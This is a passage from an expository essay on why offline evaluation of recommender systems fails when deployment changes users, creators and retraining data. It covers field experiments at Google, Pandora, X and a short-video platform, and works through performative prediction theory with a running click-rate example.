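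Dean and Morgenstern do not fit their model to data, and the model leaves out boredom, so a user who likes an item always likes it more after seeing it. They acknowledge that boredom has the opposite effect and cite evidence that people tire quickly of very similar recommendations. We therefore can't tell from the model whether a month of B would raise or lower the click rate. That depends on how real users respond, and most of the large experiments on this question concern advertising.

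### How Google isolated the change in users

Search ads resemble recommendations in that a system selects them for each visit and counts the clicks. In the early 2010s, Google's search-ads group wanted to know whether changing the ads people saw would change how willing they were to click on ads in general. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains why a long A/B test alone does not answer this question.

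Let $R(h,c)$ be the click rate of users who spent the past few months with system $h$ and are now using system $c$. A long test compares people who have had the new system all along with people who have had the old one all along. The difference has two parts:

$$
R(\text{new},\text{new})-R(\text{old},\text{old})=\underbrace{R(\text{old},\text{new})-R(\text{old},\text{old})}_{\text{immediate effect}}+\underbrace{R(\text{new},\text{new})-R(\text{old},\text{new})}_{\text{change in users}}
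$$

The change in users is often much smaller than the immediate effect, which also varies with the season and with other updates to the system. Even a small variation in the immediate effect can hide the change in users. Hohnhold and colleagues tried to correct for this with statistical models and found it "basically impossible".

The experimenters solved the problem by adding a post-period to the experiment. When the test ends, they give both groups the same system and keep measuring. If both get the old system, they compare $R(\text{new},\text{old})$ with $R(\text{old},\text{old})$. The new system no longer has an immediate effect, so any gap beyond chance must come from the groups' different histories. The experimenters also treat both groups identically for a similar period before the test, to check that the groups were alike to begin with.

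A post-period can measure the effect only after the test ends, which may be months away. Hohnhold and colleagues therefore added a second group that also receives the new system. They draw its members afresh each day from the large pool of people who normally have the old system. On any given day, the two groups differ only in that the fixed group has had the new system for weeks, so comparing them measures $R(\text{new},\text{new})-R(\text{old},\text{new})$ as it develops.

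This is also the error an offline estimate would have. A perfect off-policy estimate from the old system's log gives $R(\text{old},\text{new})$, but the company that deploys the new system will eventually get $R(\text{new},\text{new})$. Google's daily comparison therefore measures how wrong the stationarity premise has become by that day, at least where the difference comes from each user's own history.

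The studies typically ran for about three months. In ten that varied the number of ads and how Google ranked them, users' readiness to click moved gradually to a new level. The curves were roughly exponential, changing quickly at first and then more slowly, and one learning rate fitted all ten reasonably well. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, call a decline in readiness to click "ads blindness" and a rise "ads sightedness". They found that both depended on the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked, measured by the ads' relevance and the pages they led to. This suggests learned inattention more than habituation, since repetition alone would not explain why people click more after seeing good ads.

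The method may be flawed because Google tracked browser cookies rather than people, and cookies that survive for months may belong to unusual users. Hohnhold and colleagues reply that such a bias would be unlikely to follow ad quality so closely. They also ran negative controls and checked that larger changes in the ads produced larger effects. I find this fairly convincing.

These experiments show changed behaviour under identical exposure, which the premise rules out. They don't show that anyone came to like the advertised products less, since people who expect bad ads may not look at them. Because of this effect, Google reduced the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years.

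### Twenty-one months of ads on Pandora

A three-month study can be too short. Between June 2014 and April 2016, the music service Pandora randomly assigned listeners to hear different numbers of audio ads and kept each assignment unchanged for 21 months. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) analysed the results for almost 35 million listeners in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*.

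Nine groups, each with 1% of listeners, had three, four or six interruptions an hour, with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads per interruption. Another 10% of listeners formed a control group. The experiment applied only to the mobile apps, and Pandora could not always find an advertiser for a slot, so the number of ads heard differed less between groups than planned. The group with the most ads heard about 5.0 an hour and the group with the fewest about 2.7, compared with 3.6 in the control group.

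In the final month, the heaviest ad load reduced total listening by 2.9% relative to the control group, and the lightest raised it by 1.8%. Across all the groups, one extra ad an hour reduced listening by about 2.1%, with a 95% interval of 1.9% to 2.3%. These effects were small and slow to appear. A 1% increase in ads reduced listening by about 0.02% in the first month or so, and by 0.07% by the end of the experiment. The gap between the groups kept widening for over a year and mostly stabilised after 12 to 15 months.

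A second experiment on the same service varied the number of ads for more than seven million users over 18 months. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports that listening again took more than a year to settle. Subscriptions settled in under six months, so the right length for a test depends on which outcome it measures.

This is a problem for live tests as well as logs, because a one-month test at Pandora would have captured only about a third of the eventual effect.

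Goli and colleagues also attributed 18% of the final month's decline to shorter listening on days when people used the service. Another 42% came from active listeners using Pandora on fewer days, and 40% came from people not listening at all that month. A log that records what happened during each session has no entry for a session that never started. An evaluator who looked only at the average reward per session would therefore miss most of this decline, even with data from the right policy. In terms of the premise, the mix of users and visits changed more than the responses within a visit.

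Goli and colleagues tested whether Pandora could have learned all this from ordinary records. They applied several standard methods to the 18 million listeners in the control group, whose ad loads varied for reasons unrelated to the experiment. In the experiment itself, each extra ad per hour reduced listening by 2.1%.

| Method, using control-group records | Estimated loss of listening for each extra ad an hour |
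|---|---|
| Simple regression | 3.5% |
| Regression that adjusts for age, postcode and earlier behaviour | 6.3% |
| Instrumental variable based on advertisers' demand in each age group and area | 11.5% |

Adjusting for more characteristics made the estimate worse, probably in part because advertisers limit how often one person hears the same ad. People who listen for many hours use up the ads available to them and then hear fewer per hour, so heavy listening lowers ad load in addition to being a result of it. A log with known random propensities would avoid this confounding, but if it covered only one month, it would still have missed about two-thirds of the long-run effect.

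The Pandora results are evidence of changed behaviour, but not necessarily of changed taste in music. Goli and colleagues think listeners gradually noticed that the service had become worse or better and adjusted their habits. The groups were also still hearing different numbers of ads in the final month, so comparing them can't show, as a post-period could, how much of the difference would remain if everyone heard the same number again.

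### X's feed and political attitudes

Experiments on political feeds come closer to measuring preferences, because researchers ask participants what they think. In the summer of 2023, X (formerly Twitter) let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of recent posts from accounts they followed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid active American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. The main sample has 4,965 people. Before the study, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of turning the algorithm on and of turning it off.

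The algorithmic feed exposed users to considerably different content from the chronological feed. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. The algorithmic feed also had more posts from political activists and less than half as many from news organisations.

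Among people who started on the chronological feed, turning the algorithm on increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It also moved an overall index of their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. The experiment had no detectable effect on party identification or hostility between the parties.

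Turning the algorithm off did not have the opposite effect. Among people who started on the algorithmic feed, those who switched to the chronological feed moved by only 0.02 standard deviations on the same index, and not in the liberal direction. The estimate is precise enough to rule out a reversal as large as the shift from turning the algorithm on.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Of those who switched to the algorithmic feed, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Users who turn the algorithm off still follow these accounts, so the accounts' posts keep appearing in the chronological feed.

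One of their comparisons somewhat resembles Google's post-period. After the seven weeks, they compared what the chronological feed would contain for people who had used each setting. The ranking rule was the same for both groups, but the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points (about 60%) higher for those who had used the algorithmic feed. The interval is wide (2.6 to 15.5 points) because few participants ran the extension. But the result suggests that a recommender can have a lasting effect on a user's account as well as on the user's preferences. The next policy then has different posts to choose from, so the offline evaluator's $x$ has changed.

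The evidence that attitudes persist is less direct, because it comes from different people than those whose views changed when the algorithm was turned on. Participants had chosen their original feeds, or kept the default, before the study began. Gauthier and colleagues found that differences in age, education and other recorded characteristics did not explain the asymmetry between turning the algorithm on and turning it off, but they can't exclude differences in personality. A more direct test would turn the algorithm on for a random group, turn it off again, and survey the same people some weeks later.

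The X experiment shows that exposure, behaviour and attitudes changed after the algorithm was turned on. A political attitude involves wanting or valuing something, so it is much closer to a preference among posts than a click is, though not quite the same. The experiment doesn't directly test whether people with the new attitudes would choose different posts from an identical list.

Other researchers have altered feeds themselves instead of comparing the platform's own settings. Gauthier and colleagues describe an independent study on X in which a browser extension moved posts expressing partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down the algorithmic feed, which affected hostility between the parties. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) reports a larger study that assigned consenting users of Facebook, X and Reddit to an unaltered feed or to one of five new rankings, four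 of them designed to reduce polarisation. Such studies test how a ranking could affect people, but they are weaker evidence of how commercial rankings, which are designed for other purposes, already affect them.

### Experiments that found no change in attitudes

During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. According to Gauthier and colleagues, this substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their engagement, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Two related experiments reduced other kinds of content, one from politically like-minded sources and the other reshared by users. According to *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, neither reduced polarisation as measured by surveys.

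All three experiments changed what users saw, and the chronological feed also changed their behaviour. The simplest explanation for the lack of attitude change is that political attitudes are hard to change and a feed is a small part of people's lives. The null results on party identification at X fit this explanation, which should count against any claim that feeds routinely and greatly change their users' politics.

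Two other explanations are compatible with the same data. First, Meta's participants had used the algorithmic feed before the experiment, so if it had already influenced whom they followed and what they thought, turning it off might not undo that. The results at X fit this explanation. Second, the difference between the groups may understate the algorithm's effect, because participants never experienced a platform without it. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out that a chronological feed still contains posts that other people found through the algorithm and passed on.

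The evidence on YouTube is mostly about what people are shown. Gauthier and colleagues cite several studies of YouTube and Google search that found little sign of filter bubbles, in which an algorithm surrounds people with increasingly one-sided material. If a recommender doesn't narrow what people see, one supposed cause of polarisation is weaker than many critics have assumed. But varied material can also change people, and findings about what an algorithm shows don't measure how viewers respond to it.

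Even if an experiment finds no change in users' attitudes, their clicking habits may have changed in ways that matter for offline evaluation. Someone can keep the same politics but grow bored with political posts or learn to scroll past them, and either change would make an old log misleading about clicks. The surveys in these experiments asked about attitudes, whereas Google's comparison of fixed and fresh groups measured how people responded to the same system after different histories. A feed experiment could measure both. It could also randomly assign people to a feed when they first join, as Pandora did with ad loads for new listeners, so that the comparison would include people the old algorithm had not yet influenced.

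## Responses altered by users' expectations, other people and retraining

In the four-day clip log, about 62 of the 1,000 users happened to see B every day. An analyst can account for users' histories by giving these 62 more weight, since showing B every day would give everyone the same history. But during those four days, nearly everyone else was getting some A clips, nobody had heard that the service now showed only B, and the people who make A clips still had an audience. The 62 trajectories therefore show only how four days of B affect one person while the rest of the service stays the same.

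To put this in symbols, let $h$ be a user's history and let $e$ be the surroundings, meaning what users believe about the recommender, what other people are doing, and which clips exist. The surroundings are $e_0$ under the logging policy and $e_\pi$ under the target policy. For any given day, weighting users by their histories can recover at best

$$\sum_{h,a} P_\pi(h,a\mid e_0)\sum_r r\,p(r\mid h,a,e_0)$$

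where $P_\pi(h,a\mid e_0)$ is how often the target policy would produce history $h$ followed by item $a$ in the old surroundings. The service needs the same sum with $e_\pi$ in place of $e_0$. Every log entry comes from $e_0$, so no choice of weights can make up the difference, and neither can a larger log.

### Clicking with the algorithm in mind

People who know that their clicks affect later recommendations may click with that in mind. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) contrasts naive users, who do whatever they enjoy most now, with strategic users, who consider the whole series of recommendations and act on a belief about how the algorithm will react.

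Suppose a viewer would get 1 point of enjoyment from clicking on today's type A clip. She believes the click will fill her next ten days with type A clips, worth 0.3 points each, instead of a mixture worth 0.5 points each. She would lose 10 × 0.2 = 2 points later, so she scrolls past. If she knew that a coin toss chose the clips, she would click, even though her tastes and history are the same. Her click rate on type A clips in a log collected under the coin toss would therefore be higher than her click rate on them under a policy that learns from clicks.

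If people behave like this, their behaviour should depend on what they believe about the algorithm and on whether they expect future recommendations. Cen and colleagues tested both predictions with a music player they built. They recruited 750 people online and analysed 657, after removing those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. Each person had two five-minute sessions in which they could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The player picked songs at random whatever people did, so different recommendations can't explain any difference between the groups.

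At the start, the researchers told a random half of participants that they would get personalised recommendations at the end. They told the other half that the study was about what people in general like. Before the second session, they sent each person one of three messages, chosen at random. One said that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, another said the same about listening time, and the third gave no information about the algorithm.

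People told that likes mattered liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average in the second session, compared with 6.4 for those told that listening time mattered. Relative to people who got no information, the first group gave about 2.9 more likes and dislikes and the second about 3.0 fewer. The message about listening time didn't mention likes, so the drop suggests that people normally like and dislike songs partly to inform the algorithm. Expecting recommendations also led people to give 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skip 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, and spend less time on each song. They seem to have been sampling songs to teach the player their tastes.

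Participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. That could easily explain why people liked more songs after hearing that likes mattered. It is a weaker explanation for the effect of promising participants recommendations, because the promise didn't say which actions counted.

Cen and colleagues found no strong evidence that the two treatments reinforced each other, which they call surprising. If people were planning ahead, information about the algorithm should have mattered more to those who expected recommendations from it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that beliefs about an algorithm change behaviour than that people calculate the consequences of each click. But that change in behaviour is enough to violate the stationarity premise, since people who had been told different things responded differently to the same songs.

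Real platforms rarely tell users what the algorithm tracks, so the effects outside the laboratory may be smaller or less consistent. In a survey after the experiment, about 47% of participants described adapting their behaviour on their own platforms. This figure is rough, because ChatGPT classified the answers and its ten attempts varied with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. One participant hated a Blink-182 song in the experiment but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk. Others avoid liking songs they enjoy so that their feed doesn't fill up with similar ones, or use private browsing for things they don't want the algorithm to track. Likes can therefore overstate or understate how much someone enjoyed a song.

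People form these beliefs not only from their own recommendations but also from friends, news stories and tutorials on how to "train" a feed, so even a complete record of each user's history may not account for them. Live tests can mislead too. Cen and colleagues point out that a new algorithm could get more likes because users dislike its choices and are trying to steer it toward different recommendations.

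Users who choose a different algorithm themselves can be a poor guide to how others would behave under it. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2022), in *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms*, tested this for four Twitter settings, including the algorithmic feed and personalised push notifications. A randomised experiment provided the true effect of each setting, which they then tried to recover by comparing users who kept the feature with the 1% to 10% who turned it off. All four methods they used, including weighting by estimated propensities, did badly for every setting, and for three of the settings they got the direction of the effect wrong. People who change a setting probably differ from those who don't in ways that the platform hasn't recorded, possibly including their expectations of the algorithm.

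### Advertisers, creators and friends

A new policy also affects the people who supply the content. In the Bing system that Bottou and colleagues studied, every search sets off an auction among advertisers. Each advertiser bids the most it would pay for a click, and the system ranks the ads by multiplying each bid by the estimated probability of a click. A new model for estimating clicks changes which ads win and how much the advertisers pay. Advertisers track their costs and results, and may change their bids in response.

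Bottou and colleagues describe the system as a series of equations with two main outside inputs, the user's intention $u$ and the advertisers' inventory $v$, which determines the available ads and helps determine the bids. Their isolation assumption treats each page's pair $(u,v)$ as an independent draw from one fixed distribution, so advertisers are assumed to keep offering the same ads and making the same bids whichever model Bing deploys.

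Suppose an offline estimate correctly forecasts that a new model will increase clicks by 20%. If the price of a click stays the same, revenue will also rise by 20%. But if the extra clicks rarely lead to sales, advertisers may lower their bids until the average price falls by 25%. Revenue would then fall by 10%, since 1.20 × 0.75 = 0.90.

As a safeguard, Bottou and colleagues recommend estimating the advertisers' surplus, which is roughly what clicks are worth to advertisers beyond what they pay for them. A fall in surplus would be a sign that bids may drop later. They also propose methods for estimating how far a small change would move a system's equilibrium, the state in which everyone has finished adjusting to the current policy. These methods could help with a slight change to the ranking formula, but replacing a coin toss with B every day is too large a change for them.

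A live experiment doesn't easily solve the problem either. Bing can randomly assign users to one of two systems, but each auction involves several advertisers, and one advertiser's ads can reach users of both systems. An advertiser who places a single bid for all users will react to a mix of the two. Bottou and colleagues consider it "probably impossible" to control for users and advertisers at the same time.

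Creators on video and social platforms face similar incentives, and Cen and colleagues cite several studies showing that creators adjust what they post and how often. If the clip service showed B every day, people who make A clips would lose their audience. Some might give up and others might switch to B. New B clips would still be logged as "B", but next month's could be better or worse than those that earned a 32% click rate.

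Friends can also affect a user's responses by sharing clips or talking about them. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, cite a Facebook experiment in which encouragement from peers increased posting by about 0.7%. The effect is small, but more posts mean more material for other people's feeds. A record of one user's recommendations and clicks doesn't include the recommender's effects on that user's friends.

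### When the system retrains on its own effects

Retraining can make a forecast wrong even if neither the users nor their surroundings change. Suppose the clip service deploys a model that estimates which type has the higher click rate, then shows that type 90% of the time and the other type 10% of the time. B has the higher click rate in the log, so the forecast is 0.9 × 0.32 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.318 clicks a day. In the second week, users happen to click on a slightly larger share of the A clips than of the B clips. The model retrains on that week's data and starts showing A 90% of the time.

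The forecast for the original policy may still be correct, but the service is no longer running that policy. An analyst could try to evaluate the whole learning procedure instead, including its future updates. But those updates would depend on how all the service's users respond to the procedure's own recommendations, and the old log doesn't contain those responses.

Luo and colleagues studied a field experiment in which a brief change to a recommender had effects that lasted for weeks. To discourage late-night viewing, a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users asked 28 celebrities to record short clips telling viewers to go to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform added a small bonus to these clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. The bonus stopped for each user once one of the clips appeared in their feed.

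The researchers analysed 100,000 users each from the treatment and control groups. During the campaign, 18.5% of the treatment group and 2.3% of the control group received at least one reminder. The reminders had the opposite of the intended effect. In the campaign week, the treatment group used the app 13.8% more than the control group between 1 and 5 a.m. The gap was still 6.9% in the following week and 3.6% in the eighth week after the campaign. Total use was 2.1% higher in the campaign week and 0.8% to 1.0% higher for the next six weeks, although several of these later estimates are marginally significant.

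The paper reports a 93% increase in night use during the campaign for users who received a reminder because of the bonus. This percentage is probably too high, because it divides the increase by an average over all users. About a third of them never opened the app at night during the experiment, and the bonus could only reach people who did.

Luo and colleagues attribute the lasting effects to what the system learned. They think it had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity content and so had rarely shown it to them, which left the system with little evidence that could correct the mistake. The bonus produced new evidence, and the system updated its estimates of these users' interests and changed its recommendations. If this explanation is right, the users' preferences could have stayed the same throughout.

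In the eight weeks after the bonus ended, games made up a 3.9% larger share of recommendations in the treatment group than in the control group, and books a 2.4% smaller share. In the campaign week, the categories that gained most tended to be those that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the experiment. This is good evidence that the system's recommendations changed, and it is consistent with the system having updated its estimates of users' interests.

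But the users may have changed as well. They became more likely to watch recommended videos in almost every category. The increase was not concentrated in categories related to celebrities, as it should have been if the reminders had simply made people keener on celebrities. Luo and colleagues think the system had become better at choosing videos within each category. The reminders may instead have made people more attached to the platform in general. The researchers "cannot fully exclude" this, but they note that the treatment group didn't watch more live streams, which are outside the short-video recommender. A habit of staying up later is also hard to rule out, since the effect on night use outlasted the effect on total use.

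The experiment can't separate these explanations because the two groups, unlike those in Google's post-period, did not use identical systems after the campaign. The ranking formula was the same for both, but the system's estimates of the users were not, so the groups got different recommendations. The platform could have separated the explanations by restoring the pre-campaign estimates for a random half of the treatment group, or by showing both groups the same set of videos for a day.

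Retraining can also change which people appear in the data. In *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026) model several platforms that compete for the same users. A user goes to the platform they already prefer with probability $\tau$, and otherwise to the one whose model predicts them best. Each platform retrains only on the users who come to it. For any $\tau$ of at least one half, Narang and colleagues construct markets in which one platform's model eventually performs very well for its own users but arbitrarily badly for the whole population, even though there is a model that would do well for everyone.

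That platform's own log would show excellent results because the people it serves badly have gone elsewhere. The proof shows that this can happen but not how common it is. Still, an evaluator forecasting how a new model would do with a wider public can't assume that last month's visitors represent that public.

### Why a test on 1% of users can miss the effect

Companies usually begin a live test with a small share of their users. Suppose the clip service now has a million users and shows B every day to 1% of them, while a coin toss still chooses between A and B for the rest. As B's share of all showings grows, more creators rush out poor imitations of popular B clips. The click rate on B falls by 1.2 percentage points for every 10 points that B's share rises above 50%, while the click rate on A stays at 30%.

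| Users on the new policy | B's share of all showings | Click rate with B every day | Click rate with the coin toss | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.5% | 31.94% | 30.97% | +0.97 |
| 50% | 75% | 29.00% | 29.50% | −0.50 |
| 100% | 100% | 26.00% | no users left | no comparison |

In the 1% test, showing B every day raises the click rate by almost one percentage point, in line with the offline forecast of a rise from 31% to 32%. After full deployment, the click rate falls to 26%, five points below its level before the test. A longer 1% test would not reveal this drop, because creators have almost no reason to change what they make while B's share is only 50.5%.

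A test on half the users does find that the new policy is worse, but only by half a point. By then the users on the coin toss are also getting the imitations, so their click rate has fallen too, and comparing the two groups does not measure any harm they share.

Small tests can miss the effects of beliefs and retraining because few users have the new algorithm. If only 1% have it, the other 99% have little reason to talk about it, and a model trained on everyone's data will get only about 1% of that data from people using the new algorithm.

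Luo and colleagues discuss this problem in their own experiment. The platform trains its recommender on data from all users, so the treatment group's responses could have changed what the control group saw, and videos that became popular with the treatment group could also have risen in the control group's rankings. They expect this leakage to have been small, partly because only 10% of users were in the treatment group and the bonus altered only about 0.25% of those users' daily recommendations. But if the platform applied the bonus to everyone, all of its training data would come from users who were eligible for it.

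They conclude that their estimates are lower bounds on how much the recommender adapted, which is reasonable if leakage pushed the control group in the same direction as the treatment group. But full deployment doesn't always magnify the result of a small test. In the clip example, a user gains slightly from seeing B every day when few others do, but everyone loses when the whole service switches, so the small test's result has the wrong sign.

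## The size of the error according to performative prediction

When the clip service showed B to everyone, its click rate fell six points, from 32% in the log to 26%. Creators caused the drop, but bored users could have produced the same figure. Performative prediction is a branch of machine-learning theory that treats the data as a function of the deployed model, without specifying why the data change. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced it in *Performative Prediction* (2020).

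A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is about. A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. In a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give the example of a platform that expects a visitor to like a video and therefore displays it prominently, making a click more likely.

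### What the offline estimate leaves out

The theory's main device is the distribution map, the function that gives the data distribution resulting from each deployed model. If $\theta$ stands for a model's parameters, $\mathcal D(\theta)$ is the distribution of users and their responses after the company deploys that model. A loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures how badly the model does on one data point $z$, and its risk on a distribution is the average loss:

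$$\text{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal D)=\mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A model's performative risk is its risk on the data that its own deployment produces, $\text{PR}(\theta)=\text{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal D(\theta))$.

For a recommender, $z$ can contain a user's situation and the probability that the user would click on each item. The loss can be the probability of no click, so that a click rate of 32% is a loss of 0.68. Let $\phi$ be the model that was running when the company collected its log. Then

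$$
\text{PR}(\theta)=\underbrace{\text{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal D(\phi))}_{\text{what offline evaluation estimates}}+\underbrace{\text{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal D(\theta))-\text{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal D(\phi))}_{\text{steering term}}
$$

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this identity a tautology because it only adds and subtracts the same quantity. Its first term is line 2 of the proof for inverse propensity scoring, with losses in place of rewards, so a perfect offline estimate would equal that term. The steering term is the part of the new model's loss that comes from the model changing the data. If the recommender shows B every day, the first term is 0.68 and the steering term is 0.06, so the actual loss is 0.74.

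The steering term can also be negative. In the taste-formation model, the average affinity forecast from the log for showing B every day was 0.60, and the viewer's actual average was 0.81. If the loss is one minus the affinity, the steering term is −0.21. Steering doesn't have to be intentional under this definition, so an unintended drop in quality counts just as much. Google's comparison of fixed and fresh groups of users measured the part of the steering term that came from users' own histories.

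### A limit on the steering term

Two assumptions make it possible to limit the size of the steering term without knowing what causes it. The first is that similar users produce similar losses, so that $|\ell(z;\theta)-\ell(z';\theta)|\le L\,\lVert z-z'\rVert$ for some number $L$, the Lipschitz constant of the loss. The second is that similar models produce similar data:

$$W(\mathcal D(\theta),\mathcal D(\phi))\le\varepsilon\,\lVert\theta-\phi\rVert$$

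Here $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance achievable by pairing users in one distribution with users in the other. The number $\varepsilon$ is the sensitivity of the distribution map. If $\varepsilon=0$, every model produces the same data and the stationarity premise holds.

The limit follows in two steps. Within each pair, the two losses differ by at most $L$ times the distance between the partners, so the average losses differ by at most $L$ times the Wasserstein distance. The second assumption then limits that distance:

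$$|\text{steering term}|\le L\,W(\mathcal D(\theta),\mathcal D(\phi))\le L\,\varepsilon\,\lVert\theta-\phi\rVert$$

In the clip example, let $\theta$ be the share of showings that go to B. The coin toss gives $\theta=0.5$ and showing B every day gives $\theta=1$, so the distance between them is 0.5. When only B is shown, a fall of one percentage point in its click rate raises the loss by 0.01, so $L=1$. The click rate on B falls by 1.2 percentage points for every 10 points that B's share rises above 50%, so $\varepsilon=0.12$. The limit is 1 × 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.06, which equals the error in this case.

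The alternating candidate also has a share of 0.5, so its distance from the coin toss is zero and its forecast of 31% stands. This assumes only the share matters, not the order of the clips. Whether the service can tell which candidate is better therefore depends on $\varepsilon$.

| Assumed sensitivity $\varepsilon$ | Largest possible steering term for B every day | Possible click rate for B every day |
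|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 32% |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 31.5% to 32.5% |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 31% to 33% |
| 0.12 | 0.06 | 26% to 38% |

Showing B every day is sure to win only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.02. The service would have to know that moving B's share by 10 points changes click rates by less than 0.2 points, and no amount of data from the coin toss would establish that.

Data from a closer policy would help more. Suppose the service had once run a policy with a B share of 0.9 and found a click rate on B of 27.2%. Showing B every day is only 0.1 away from that policy, so with $\varepsilon=0.12$ the click rate on B when it is shown every day must lie between 26.0% and 28.4%. The service could reject that candidate without running it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe an algorithm that uses this reasoning to decide which models are worth deploying.

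### Why one policy's log does not reveal the sensitivity

The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ measures how the data differ between models, so it can't be determined from the coin-toss log, which contains data from only one model. A service with $\varepsilon=0$ and a service with $\varepsilon=0.12$ could have identical logs at a share of 0.5. The next section proves a stronger version of this result for logs of whole trajectories.

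With two deployments, the service can calculate how much the data changed between them. The click rate on B fell by 4.8 points when its share rose from 0.5 to 0.9, so $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.048/0.4 = 0.12. But the definition requires the inequality to hold for every pair of models, and the click rate might fall more steeply as the share rises from 0.9 to 1. The service therefore can't set an upper limit on $\varepsilon$ without an assumption about the models it hasn't deployed, even if it has logs from several others.

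Thresholds can make the sensitivity very large. Suppose every user stops clicking on B once its share passes 80%. Moving the share from 79% to 81% would cut the click rate on B from 32% to zero, so $\varepsilon$ would be at least 0.32/0.02 = 16. Smaller steps across the threshold give larger values without limit, so no finite $\varepsilon$ works. If users' thresholds were instead spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the click rate would fall steadily and $\varepsilon$ would be 0.64. The sensitivity therefore depends heavily on whether users reach their limits together, as they might after a widely shared news story, or one by one.

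*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) points out that jumps are common wherever people act on a prediction only when it passes a cutoff. Schools, for example, may offer extra help only to students whose predicted chance of graduating is low. A recommender that always shows the top-ranked item also has a cutoff, so when two items are nearly tied, a tiny change in the model's parameters can change what everyone sees. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention a version of the theory that measures the distance between models by their predictions instead of their parameters. This seems to suit recommenders better, although a small change in predictions can still reverse a ranking.

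### Models that look best on their own data

A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that the stable model produces. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss after its own deployment:

$$
\theta_{\text{PS}}\in\arg\min_\theta\text{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal D(\theta_{\text{PS}})),\qquad
\theta_{\text{PO}}\in\arg\min_\theta\text{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal D(\theta))
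$$

In the clip example, the stable share of B is two-thirds. At that share, the click rate on B has fallen to 30%, the same as the rate on A, so the service finds no reason in its data to change the mix. We assume that B's click rate stays at 32% whenever its share is 50% or less.

| B's share | Forecast from a perfect log made at a share of two-thirds | Click rate after deployment |
|---|---|---|
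| 0% | 30% | 30% |
| 50% | 30% | 31% |
| 66.7% | 30% | 30% |
| 100% | 30% | 26% |

The coin toss, with a share of 50%, is optimal, but it scores the same as every other policy when evaluated on the log made at the stable point. Collecting more data under the same policy would only confirm the tie. By definition, the stable model has the lowest possible loss on data gathered at the stable point, so those data can't be used to show that another model is better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such points to echo chambers. If a company has retrained the same system for years and no candidate beats it offline, the system may be very good or merely stable.

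Retraining can lead to a stable point without anyone aiming for one. Perdomo and colleagues study a company that repeatedly fits the best model to the data its last model produced:

$$\theta_{k+1}=\arg\min_\theta\text{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal D(\theta_k))$$

*Performative Prediction* proves that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if $\varepsilon<\gamma/\beta$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the most the data can move when the deployed model moves by one unit, $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss curves upward away from the best model, and $\beta$ measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes with the data. Moving the data by one unit moves the best-fitting model by at most $\beta/\gamma$, so each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If this ratio is 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance by a factor of at least 1,000.

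Under these conditions, the stable point is also fairly close to the optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues show that the two are at most $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$ apart, where $L$ is the loss's Lipschitz constant. But retraining can fail to converge if the loss has no curvature, and the loss in the clip example has none. After a month of B every day, the service would find a higher click rate on A and switch entirely to A. Once creators were making good B clips again, B would have the higher rate and the service would switch back.

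### What online learning guarantees

Smaller adjustments can prevent this cycle. If the service starts from the coin toss, then raises B's share slightly whenever B has the higher click rate and lowers it whenever A does, the share settles at about two-thirds. The overall click rate drops from 31% to 30%, even though each adjustment favors the option with the higher click rate.

Farina and Perdomo prove a similar result for no-regret algorithms, a large class of learning algorithms whose average loss over many rounds is not much higher than that of the best single model, judged on the same data after the fact. Picking at random among all the models such an algorithm has deployed is approximately stable, and becomes more stable with more rounds. The proof needs no limit on $\varepsilon$ and allows jumps, but it assumes that losses have an upper limit and that the company is willing to randomise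 among its past models. The versions for gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model in small steps, also require a convex loss, meaning one without separate valleys in which the method could get stuck.

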